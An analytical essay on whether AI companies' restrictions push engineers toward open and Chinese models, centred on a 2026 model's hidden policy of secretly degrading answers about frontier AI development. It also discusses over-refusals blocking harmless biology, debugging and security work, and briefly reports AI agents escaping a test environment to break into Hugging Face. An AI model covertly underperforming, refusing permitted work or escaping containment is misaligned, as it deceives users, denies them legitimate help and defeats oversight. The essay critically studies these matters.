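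An earlier dispute suggests that neutrality may not prevent a quarrel. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a large group of researchers proposed rules for the most capable models, possibly including licences for developers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning course provider fast.ai and a well-known supporter of open models, responded with an essay arguing that licensing and surveillance could concentrate power and undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment.

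People in the AI safety community later disagreed about who was to blame for the hostility. One commenter in an online discussion thought the community had brought it on itself by failing to appreciate what open-source advocates fear about concentrated power. The paper had acknowledged Howard's points on page 31, but one page of a long paper would hardly be enough for someone who thinks the distribution of power is the whole issue. The commenter accepted that some people would always be angry, but thought that fewer people could have been angry, and less intensely. The commenter also refused to blame technology enthusiasts and venture capitalists for all of the bitterness over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024.

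One of the paper's lead authors rejected most of this. Several of the researchers had written about the dangers of concentrated power before, and in the author's view Howard was reacting to the idea of licensing, which he found morally outrageous however politely anyone put it. The author argued that anyone who tries to influence policy will make people angry. Researchers who tried to offend nobody would have to hide what they believed, and the public would never hear the full case for a policy. But the author conceded that the paper should have discussed the concentration of power more.

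The author has the better account of Howard himself. In a public discussion, the researchers asked him whether he would still want to publish an AI system that turned out to resemble an atomic bomb more than the right to vote. He replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. A change of tone would not have resolved that disagreement. The commenter may still be right about undecided engineers who read the exchange, since a longer answer on concentrated power could have won some of them over. Neither side could say how many such engineers there were.

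Howard objected to licences and to who would hold power under them. Rules about offensive output played no part in the dispute, so he would have been just as angry if the AI safety community had disowned every speech restriction in the industry. The dispute also shows a gap in Alexander's advice. He would let the community support good policies that happen to damage open-weight models, which could easily include a licensing scheme, but someone like Howard would see support for such a scheme as taking a side.

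## The Claude Fable 5 restrictions of June 2026

Howard had warned that safety rules could concentrate power in a few companies, and Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 was a concrete example. The model came with new restrictions on four subjects. The launch announcement listed three of them. The fourth, on help with building frontier AI models, appeared only in the 319-page system card. Engineers who asked for such help would get deliberately weakened answers without being told. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologised and changed the policy.

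This episode is a good test of the critic's first three premises, because the restriction is documented, the company gave a safety reason for it, and many of the engineers who reacted used their own names. The test is inexact because the critic complained about speech restrictions, and none of the four new restrictions concerned offensive or partisan output. The episode tests the wider claim that engineers resent any restriction they think a company has wrongly labelled as safety.

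### Three announced restrictions and a hidden one

In its launch post, Anthropic named the restricted subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier detected one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead of Fable, and the user got a notice. In early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions did not involve this fallback.

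Anthropic gave a reason for each restriction. Models of this class can carry out several stages of a cyberattack, so the classifiers covered offensive work in general as well as exploit writing. In biology, the company had tested the model on a type of virus that delivers gene therapies. Without special training, the model was better than models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had also found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and worried that developers would release the copies without safeguards.

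The passage on frontier model development was in section 1.5 of the system card. Anthropic has since rewritten it, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong essay from the day after the release, reproduces the original. The restriction covered requests such as building the systems for a model's initial training, spreading that training over many machines, or designing chips for it. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. The three methods Anthropic listed were altering the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of its weights. The current system card adds that early prototypes of the restriction made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which Anthropic describes as apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

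The original passage gave two reasons. Anthropic feared speeding up AI development, especially by helping other developers build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service also prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would catch the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those few organisations could still have been heavily affected. If 0.1 per cent of organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 30 per cent of their requests would have been affected. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that train large models presumably use Claude far more than the average customer.

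### Secrecy

Lambert, who builds open models, objected on the day of the release. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". After the reversal, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He had expected the company to restrict AI research eventually.

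A hidden restriction also harms people whose requests it never affects, because they can't rule it out as the cause of a poor answer. Suppose that 5 per cent of Fable's ordinary answers are poor (the figure is invented). The restriction would then cause only about one in 170 of the poor answers an average user receives, but about nine in ten of those received by an engineer at an organisation where it weakened 30 per cent of requests. Engineers who don't know whether their organisation is affected in this way have no good way to tell whether the restriction caused a poor answer.

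Many people who work on AI safety were in this position. According to the LessWrong essay, hardly any of the author's friends who do safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable as a result. Much of their work, such as studying how models behave internally or how to make training safer, is close to ordinary model development. The essay also points out that users can't report a mistaken block they can't see. Anthropic would therefore have less reason to make the filter more precise, and could widen it without anyone outside noticing.

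The AI safety community had another reason to be disturbed. One of its central fears is a scheming model, which pretends to help while secretly doing poor work or pursuing a different goal. The essay argues that, to the user, Fable would have behaved much like this, but for Anthropic's purposes instead of its own. One of the risks Anthropic itself assesses is a misaligned Claude undermining research at other AI developers. The essay doesn't accuse Anthropic of being misaligned with humanity, but argues that the company set a dangerous precedent.

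Even members of the AI safety community who weren't worried about its reputation, or about losing engineers as allies, could oppose the hidden restriction because it normalized companies building models that deceive their users.

### Keeping others out of AI research

Other critics would have objected even to an open restriction. While the restriction was still hidden, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) disliked the idea of a model corrupting its answers purely to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He found the justification, that models might soon speed up their own improvement, "pretty science-fiction". He welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible, but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

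Howard argued that if a company believes AI research should slow down, it should forbid itself to use its best model for that research and give everyone else access. The frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition", he said, and no single company would become too powerful. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard himself doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement, so he was accusing Anthropic of inconsistency rather than proposing a policy.

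His "by definition" is too strong, because a competitor with access to the best model could use it to overtake the company that made it. But he is right that a rule that exempts the leader doesn't slow it down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown, but that developers everywhere would have to coordinate it, because otherwise the least cautious would catch up. That explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone, but not why outsiders should trust it to be the company that continues.

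The system card suggests that the danger was less immediate than the restriction implied. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. It also saw no sign that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These findings don't make the restriction pointless, because a model can be useful to a rival without doing either. But they do mean that the restriction burdened researchers right away in order to prevent a harm that was only forecast.

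Some researchers took the restriction as an insult. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that works on open-source AI, said in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Lambert argues that ideas become accepted when independent researchers test them, so research can't advance inside a single company. He proposed that Anthropic give academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards, after checking who they are. Anthropic was already planning a similar programme for biologists.

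Behnam Neyshabur had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his sarcastic summary of the policy, in which Claude apologises for being no help with cancer and for becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Neyshabur thought concentrating such abilities in one place would slow science and be bad for humanity overall. His criticism is important evidence for the critic's second premise because he is the kind of engineer whose support a frontier company would want to keep.

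### Harmless requests

Complaints about over-refusals, which Anthropic calls false positives, mostly concerned the three visible restrictions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade the day after the release, though Fable answered it normally a day later. One of Lambert's readers asked why so little work had followed a 2012 paper on a branch of machine learning, and the question was flagged. A programmer reported on LessWrong that they got a cybersecurity warning when they asked about debugging, then opened a new chat and received the help they wanted. They described the rejection as jarring and "kind of offensive", and were surprised to feel that way.

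Anthropic had knowingly accepted this to release the model sooner. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Most sessions were unaffected, but regular users could run into the filters often. If every session carried a 5 per cent risk of fallback, someone who opened 20 sessions a week would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one fallback that week. In practice the risk varied with the user's work, so a biologist would have met the filter constantly while many other people never saw it.

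In Anthropic's own tests, the safeguards' effect on performance depended heavily on the task. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. Fable triggered a safeguard in 20.9 per cent of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7, so the safeguards removed about 70 per cent of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable scored 80 per cent and Mythos 80.3, so the safeguards made almost no difference. These figures don't separate mistaken blocks from justified ones.

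People react differently to a false positive when they doubt the motive for the filter. The programmer with the debugging question was annoyed, but could see that the filter had misclassified debugging as hacking. An AI researcher whose harmless request triggers the filter on model development may conclude that the company doesn't want the work done.

### Safety as cover for competition

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the fourth restriction and didn't hide it, citing its own terms of service. Lambert described the release as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He argued, in part, that if Anthropic really considered AI research as dangerous as hacking or biology, it should have built the same kind of filter for it or held the model back until it could.

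The most damaging comment for the AI safety community came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. He wrote that the policy had made it much more respectable to argue that companies use AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Yitz made a similar prediction in 2022, but expected the damage to come from squeamishness about pictures and stories. Goldman reports that AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also joined the protest, so the policy strained relations with existing allies as well as potential ones.

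After the reversal, Anthropic gave a further reason for keeping the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company's statement that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it didn't want adversaries to use Claude to erode this advantage, for example by improving their own chips. Anthropic also described bans on building competing systems as standard in the industry. It had now justified the same restriction by the pace of AI development, its terms of service and American national security. All three reasons could be sincere, but they justify different filters. For example, an American university could be exempt from a filter meant to stop foreign adversaries, but not from one meant to slow AI development in general.

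One LessWrong post defended Anthropic against the charge of bad faith, arguing that an action can benefit the company and still be good for society. It suggested judging Anthropic by what it did next, such as whether it pressed for regulation or a general pause and whether Fable would still help with safety research. This is fairer than treating every profitable safety measure as a trick. The distillation filter protected Anthropic's business just as plainly, yet it attracted much less anger. Users could see it working, and it didn't obstruct research they considered their own. Lambert doubted Anthropic's account of distillation, but mainly because he thought the company had published too few facts.

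Neither Lambert nor Andrew Ng objected to every restriction. Lambert found the visible biology and cyber filters frustrating, but wrote that Anthropic had every right to impose them and was "intellectually consistent" in doing so. Ng, whose former team at Google published the design behind today's language models, thought some limits, such as those on hacking and bioweapons, seemed well justified. He objected to the limit on building competing models, which he compared to Microsoft forbidding its customers to write competing software with its tools.

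Their reactions support the critic's belief that people who resent one restriction can accept another, but they don't support drawing the line between speech and capability. The limit on frontier model development was a capability restriction, and Lambert and Ng objected to it because they thought it protected a company from its competitors rather than the public from an attacker. An AI safety organisation that opposed all speech restrictions and defended all capability restrictions would have had to side with Anthropic.

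Even the biology filter was not acceptable to everyone. A researcher who builds language models of genomes commented under Lambert's second post that they wouldn't even try to talk to Fable. Lambert and Howard were angry, but they did not reject safety as a goal. Lambert called Anthropic's conduct "anti-safety" and Howard called it "the opposite of the safe path". They disputed the company's right to speak for safety, which is a milder result than the critic feared.

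### The reversal and the case for the original policy

Anthropic kept the restriction but announced late on 10 June that it would make it visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories, and programmers who used the model through their own software would get a refusal with a reason. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that visible safeguards "can be probed". An attacker who is notified of every block can keep changing the wording until a request gets through. The British AISI had already published a method that automates this search. A visible filter therefore has to block many requests beyond the ones it is meant to stop, or a small change of wording will defeat it. A hidden filter can be much narrower, because an attacker who receives a slightly worse answer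 can't easily tell whether the filter acted. Anthropic said this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Making the filter visible therefore meant blocking more harmless work. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and the revised passage in its system card omits the estimate of 0.03 per cent. A LessWrong user soon reported being downgraded to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, though they thought Opus's answer was good.

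A LessWrong reviewer of the system card partly defended Anthropic, arguing that it had good reason to keep its best model from helping rivals and had chosen the method that would directly affect the fewest people. The reviewer added that users who complained about the filters were comparing Fable with an unrestricted model that Anthropic was never going to release to them, when their realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 all the time. But the reviewer still considered the hidden restriction a serious mistake because it would worry far more people than it affected, and thought a visible downgrade in ten times as many cases would do less harm.

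The reviewer also pointed out that companies already restrict models in ways users can't see, since fine-tuning teaches a model to steer away from sex and violence without telling the user. But those restrictions apply to everyone, and outsiders can study them by trying many prompts. Fable would have identified work from a particular kind of customer and made it worse, using methods that Anthropic chose partly because they were hard to detect.

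*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cyber filter too, if hidden filters are so much harder to defeat. One possible answer is that a defender who asked Fable to check software could get a deliberately poor check and conclude the software was safe. But hidden weakening creates the same problem for an AI researcher, who could build on code that Fable deliberately wrote badly.

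It is also unclear whether secrecy would have worked against the adversaries Anthropic had in mind. One commenter expected Chinese developers to study the model for a few hours and learn to recognise the weakened answers, which would leave only ordinary users deceived. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's full ability at AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. The second argument seems stronger for work whose quality is hard to measure, such as suggesting a research idea, than for code whose speed can be tested.

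The speed of the reversal is some evidence for the critic's sixth premise, that public opposition can change what companies do. Anthropic gave in within two days to a coalition that included customers, competitors, a former employee and safety researchers. But the coalition's request was specific and easy to grant. Those who wanted the whole category removed, such as Willison, did not succeed. In September Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, in the same two forms, and the public one still had restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

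The reversal satisfied some critics more than others. According to the same LessWrong reviewer, Dean Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and he considered the remaining restrictions crude but basically necessary. Lambert gave the company credit for changing course quickly but said the reversal had not restored his trust.

### From complaint to action

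The episode strongly supports the second premise if "speech restrictions" is changed to "restrictions that engineers think are mislabelled". It provides much less evidence about the third premise, that resentful engineers respond by building or adopting open-weight or Chinese models.

Lambert provides the best evidence for it. He wrote that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized" his peers who build open models, and that he felt more motivated to keep open AI research viable. But these people were already building open models, so they hadn't defected. More motivation could still make them work faster or help them raise money, which would shorten the open-weight lag even if no one defected. Lambert hoped for a stronger open-source movement in the United States, and none of these critics proposed moving to Chinese models.

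Willison, however, used Fable to plan a new tool and fix bugs in his software during the same two days in which he criticised the policy, and he praised how proactive it was. Lambert said that once the restriction was visible, he could easily test whether it affected his work and could live with it. Both had strong objections and large public audiences, but the model was good enough that Willison kept using it and Lambert stayed interested.

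The safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable came closest to leaving, but their main reason disappeared when Anthropic made the restriction visible. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft restricted Fable internally because prompts and answers had to be stored for up to 30 days for Anthropic's new classifiers. That storage requirement was also a safety measure, but it did not involve refusing requests.

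Ng believed the episode was significantly speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. However, he blamed both Anthropic and the American government, whose export-control order of 12 June led the company to suspend Fable for everyone. The order came only three days after the release, so any move to open models that summer could be a reaction to Anthropic's actions or the government's.

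## Whether restrictions drive engineers to open and Chinese models

Nobody can test Ng's claim directly because no one records why engineers change models. But usage figures show roughly how many people switched and when, and the timing rules out many possible explanations.

### The fall on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models from one account. According to the newspaper Dawn, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of its usage fell from 55 per cent in January 2026 to 33 per cent in June, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. This looks like the defection that the critic on LessWrong predicted.

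The restrictions on Fable 5 can't explain most of the fall, because Anthropic didn't introduce them until 9 June. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which follows the platform's nine largest vendors, put Chinese developers at 52 per cent of tokens by mid-April, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. That left at most 48 per cent for all other vendors, so the three American companies had lost at least 7 of the 22 points two months before Fable came out. If they lost share at a steady rate from January to June, they lost only about 3 points after 9 June, and price cuts and the government's export-control order must account for some of those. Fable also didn't exist in January, so Anthropic could fall below its January share only if users left its older models too.

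A model's share of traffic can fall without users leaving it. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew about elevenfold in the year to April, and CodeSOTA's figures imply that traffic to non-Chinese developers still grew about sixfold. Most of the new traffic went to Chinese models, and some of it probably wouldn't have existed at Claude's prices.

Token counts also understate the premium vendors' share of spending, because they charge 10 to 30 times as much per token, according to CodeSOTA. If the three American companies charged ten times as much as everyone else on the platform, their 33 per cent of usage in June would still have accounted for 83 per cent of spending, compared with 92 per cent in January.

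OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, estimates that the platform handles only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's language-model traffic. That figure is rough, but the digest gives a sound reason for the platform's bias towards open models. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, while people who want to compare models and prices have more reason to use a service like OpenRouter. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled just under a third of requests in June on Vercel, another platform for developers.

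Even so, many Americans use Chinese models. 王 (2026) writes in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* that Chinese models had more than 30 per cent of American companies' OpenRouter traffic every week after February, peaking at 46 per cent. A user uploaded this commentary to a Chinese news site, so its figures deserve some caution, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the best public count of downloads, tracking about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, while American models had 723 million. Hugging Face (2026) reported that spring that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. The shift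 to Chinese models was therefore well under way before Fable was publicly known.

CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) says Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen on its site in 2026 up to mid-August. Fortune (2026) gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta from the same Hugging Face report.

These numbers compare Chinese open models with American ones. A programmer who replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen may never have paid for a closed model. Meta also published few open models in the year Qwen pulled ahead, so Qwen's lead partly reflects a lack of American competition. Lambert and Brand found that two large American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, attracted roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for models of that size.

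Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that repeatedly fetches the same model adds many downloads, while a bank that copies a model once for thousands of employees adds one. Most downloads are of models far too small to replace Claude. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, states that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads of models whose size is known, and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent. The models that could compete with Claude at programming come from newer developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* likened these developers' adoption to a rounding error.

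If people choose open models to escape speech restrictions, the most permissive developers should be gaining share. In the Future of Free Speech test, Meta's and Mistral's models answered nearly all the controversial requests, while Alibaba's answered only about half. Yet by February 2026, 69 per cent of new models made by further training an open model started from Alibaba's Qwen. The share for Meta's Llama had fallen from a peak of 44 per cent to 11, and the share for European models, mostly Mistral's, from 58 to 4.

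The comparison is imperfect because an owner can train the refusals out of Qwen, and the version tested may not be the one people download. But the timing is also evidence against speech restrictions as a cause, since Chinese models overtook American ones while Anthropic's and Google's models were becoming much more willing to discuss controversial subjects. An engineer who mainly wanted a chatbot without such limits could have moved to Grok, which is American.

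### Price

Revolut, a European online bank, is the clearest case of engineers changing models in large numbers. It moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The move fits the critic's prediction in size and direction, but the company made the decision, and the benefit it reported was lower cost. It is unknown whether its engineers resented Claude's refusals or would have preferred to keep Claude.

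List prices alone nearly explain the saving. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5. Replacing Fable 5 with GLM-5.2 would save 91 per cent if the work took the same number of tokens. Revolut's engineers may have used cheaper Claude models, which would reduce the expected saving, but a price gap this large could persuade a company to switch even if it had never seen a refusal. The cheaper model is also good enough for some tasks. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page from a single request.

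Other companies give similar reasons. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. Cybernews also cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year. The executives may not follow through, and their reasons may differ from their engineers', but companies are under pressure to save money. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in June that about 60 per cent of companies were already limiting their AI spending in some way, according to 龙.

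Prices then moved the other way. 王 reports that in mid-August DeepSeek raised the output price of its best model by 350 per cent, while OpenAI cut its flagship's price by 80 per cent. Downloads of Chinese models kept growing, but this doesn't show that price was unimportant, because downloading the weights is free whatever DeepSeek charges for running them. Testing that would require usage figures, which 王 doesn't give.

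### The export-control order

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Screening every user's nationality would have been very complicated, so the company turned both models off for everyone, although its older models kept working. The outage lasted 18 days, according to 王.

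In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It added that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

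Customers lost Fable because officials thought its restrictions were too weak. A campaign to loosen them would not have prevented the outage and might have made one more likely. This weakens the critic's argument, because the event that did most to make American models look unreliable came from a demand for tighter control.

Losing access to Claude Fable 5 gave people a reason to consider alternatives. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Dawn that losing Fable made him realise "it's almost like a drug", and that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. OpenAI soon agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, so switching to another American company offered little protection. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and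 their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, took advantage by announcing that its new model would be open and timing the first release for 5:21, apparently a reference to the time Anthropic had received the order. Its shares surged. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, Thorbecke argues that Chinese developers could now advertise reliability as well as low prices. But Thorbecke also describes a price war that had already begun, with DeepSeek at the top of OpenRouter's rankings after making a 75 per cent discount permanent in May.

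An engineer who switched because of the outage was reacting to a control over who may use a model, not to a refusal. The critic could still cite this as partial support, because a measure taken in the name of security did make Chinese models more attractive. But the government took that measure, and the AI safety community would not have changed anything by disowning every speech restriction in the industry.

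### Companies that want their own model

Some firms switched before the outage, for reasons that better service from Anthropic wouldn't have removed. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as its own. Within a day a developer found an identifier showing that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to 王, Cursor's founder admitted this and said the company had compared all the available base models and found Kimi the strongest.

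Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and counts OpenAI among its investors, did the same openly in August. It trained Kimi K3 further for two months on 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the share of legal tasks the model completed in full rose from 10.8 to 19.7 per cent. Harvey gave cost and control as its reasons. Thomson Reuters spent $40 million on a model it built on Qwen. Its head of technology compared using someone else's model to renting a house, saying that you can live there comfortably for years and still own nothing at the end.

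王 thinks such companies fear that either the government or their supplier could cut off their access to a model. A supplier can also raise its prices, change its terms, or start selling the same product as its customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do in law and programming. Open weights help with all of these risks because the customer can keep and alter the model. Removing every refusal from Claude wouldn't address them, because customers such as Harvey still couldn't download it.

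Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes the general version of this argument. In remarks that 龙 quotes, he says that a technology company won't want to hand its core abilities to a black box it can't control. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditing, modification, privacy, security, ownership of decisions and cost among the attractions of open models. Refusals aren't on the list, but an engineer frustrated by them might also say they want "control", so restrictions remain a possible motive.

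### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

In one prominent case, the reason for choosing a model is known. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to quickly analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Pouladian had warned that they might have chosen GLM-5.2 for reasons other than refusals.

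Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case in which restrictions drove engineers to an open Chinese model. The team first tried the leading closed models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*) through their makers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team turned to GLM-5.2 only after these attempts failed. It ran the model on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords and attack data in-house, which Hugging Face describes as a "second benefit".

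Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this story, but its account is more believable because it tried closed models first. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf gave the same order of events at a conference in Helsinki and added that the company had tried several models before it turned to an open one.

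Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence that restrictions cause people to use Chinese models, but it concerns a capability restriction, specifically over-refusal in computer security. Blocking a stranger who submits the same commands may still be right. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Verified access for security teams would have solved its problem.

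The effect could spread beyond one company. According to Fortune (2026), the use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack did. A security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* found it ironic that the defenders ended up with a Chinese model, given where many cyber threats originate. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, partly to avoid being locked out by safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security professionals to plan for such lockouts. If security teams follow this advice, restrictions will have led many of them to adopt open-weight models, though perhaps only as a backup, since a team can keep GLM-5.2 for emergencies and still pay for Claude the rest of the year.

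### Using open models and building them

The critic predicted that engineers would advance open models as well as support Chinese ones. The open-weight lag shrinks only when somebody builds a better open model, and Revolut's 2,000 engineers don't improve Chinese models merely by writing code with them.

Customers can help indirectly by paying. Moonshot's annualized revenue nearly tripled in three months, according to 王, and the company is negotiating for up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn from selling its models on their clouds. But a firm that runs freely available weights on its own hardware may pay the developer nothing. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 was excellent publicity for Zhipu but probably brought it little money.

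Companies that build open models rarely cite refusals as their reason. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. According to Hugging Face's summer report, they tuned many of these models for their own chips, so the models also advertise their hardware. In March, three months before the Fable restrictions, Nvidia formed an alliance to build American open models, with Cursor as a member. Lambert and Brand also want more investment in open models, and they argue for it in their report by documenting how far Chinese models have pulled ahead.

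Lambert is also the clearest exception, since he wrote in June that the hidden Fable restriction had galvanised him and his peers. The Stable Diffusion user who bought their own chips is another. Both are examples of the motive the critic described, but no funder seems to have said it funded an open model because of a company's restrictions.

Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese models that their publishers had trained further, compressed or adapted to particular chips. An engineer who leaves Anthropic to work on an American open model may therefore end up improving a Chinese one.

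### The letters of July

Two letters that month came close to the "concrete actions" that the critic expected. On 22 July a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and two of his officials on behalf of nearly 200 American start-ups, asking them to use targeted safeguards instead of banning Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports the group's warning that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. These founders publicly defended access to Chinese models, but they feared a ban that would put them out of business.

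Two days later Microsoft and others published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". By the time Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*, the letter had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure and weakens competition. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models over "safety" concerns. He thinks this is reasonable after what happened to Fable. The quotation marks around "safety" are his, and suggest that the word had lost some credibility with at least one prominent engineer.

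But OpenAI signed the letter too, so it was hardly a protest against the frontier companies. Anthropic did not sign it, and published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, but he warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

On 28 July, seven weeks after the Fable backlash, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The critic predicted that mixing safety with censorship would lose the AI safety community the support of highly capable engineers, but a large number of them publicly backed one of its more ambitious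 ideas. The signatories are a selected group, since anyone who had quit in disgust couldn't sign as an employee, but they show that the community still had a good deal of support among such engineers.

The frontier companies also had plenty of customers. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion, about twice the figure its finance chief had given for 2025. Revenue can grow even as some engineers switch to other models, especially in a market expanding this fast, but these figures make it hard to argue that such losses had seriously weakened either company.

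### How much restrictions explain

Refusals drove Hugging Face to GLM-5.2, and they may have contributed to other switches to open or Chinese models without anyone mentioning them. A manager justifying a new supplier to the finance department will talk about cost, even if the programmers have complained about blocked requests for months. Resentment over refusals could also make people willing to switch for a smaller discount.

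Comparing professions would help separate these causes. The price of a token is the same for everyone, but the filters mostly block people who work in security and biology. If refusals drive people away, those people should be leaving closed models faster than web developers are. OpenRouter and the frontier companies probably have the records to check this, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

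On current evidence, restrictions are probably a minor cause of the general move to Chinese models but an important one in computer security. The evidence is weaker for speech restrictions, which none of the companies that switched gave as a reason.

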